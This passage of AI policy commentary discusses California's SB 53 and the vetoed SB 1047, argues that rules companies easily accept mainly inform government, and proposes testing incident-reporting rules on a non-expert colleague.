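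This also helps to explain why such laws pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, which leading developers were already publishing. Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing, annual audits and the ability to shut a model down. A rule that companies can easily accept may be worth having for the information it gives the government, but it is unlikely to change how a careless company behaves.

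Before adopting a rule, the official could give a colleague who knows nothing about AI the draft and short descriptions of five real incidents, and ask which ones a company would have to report. If the colleague can't tell, applying the rule takes more expertise than it seems to.
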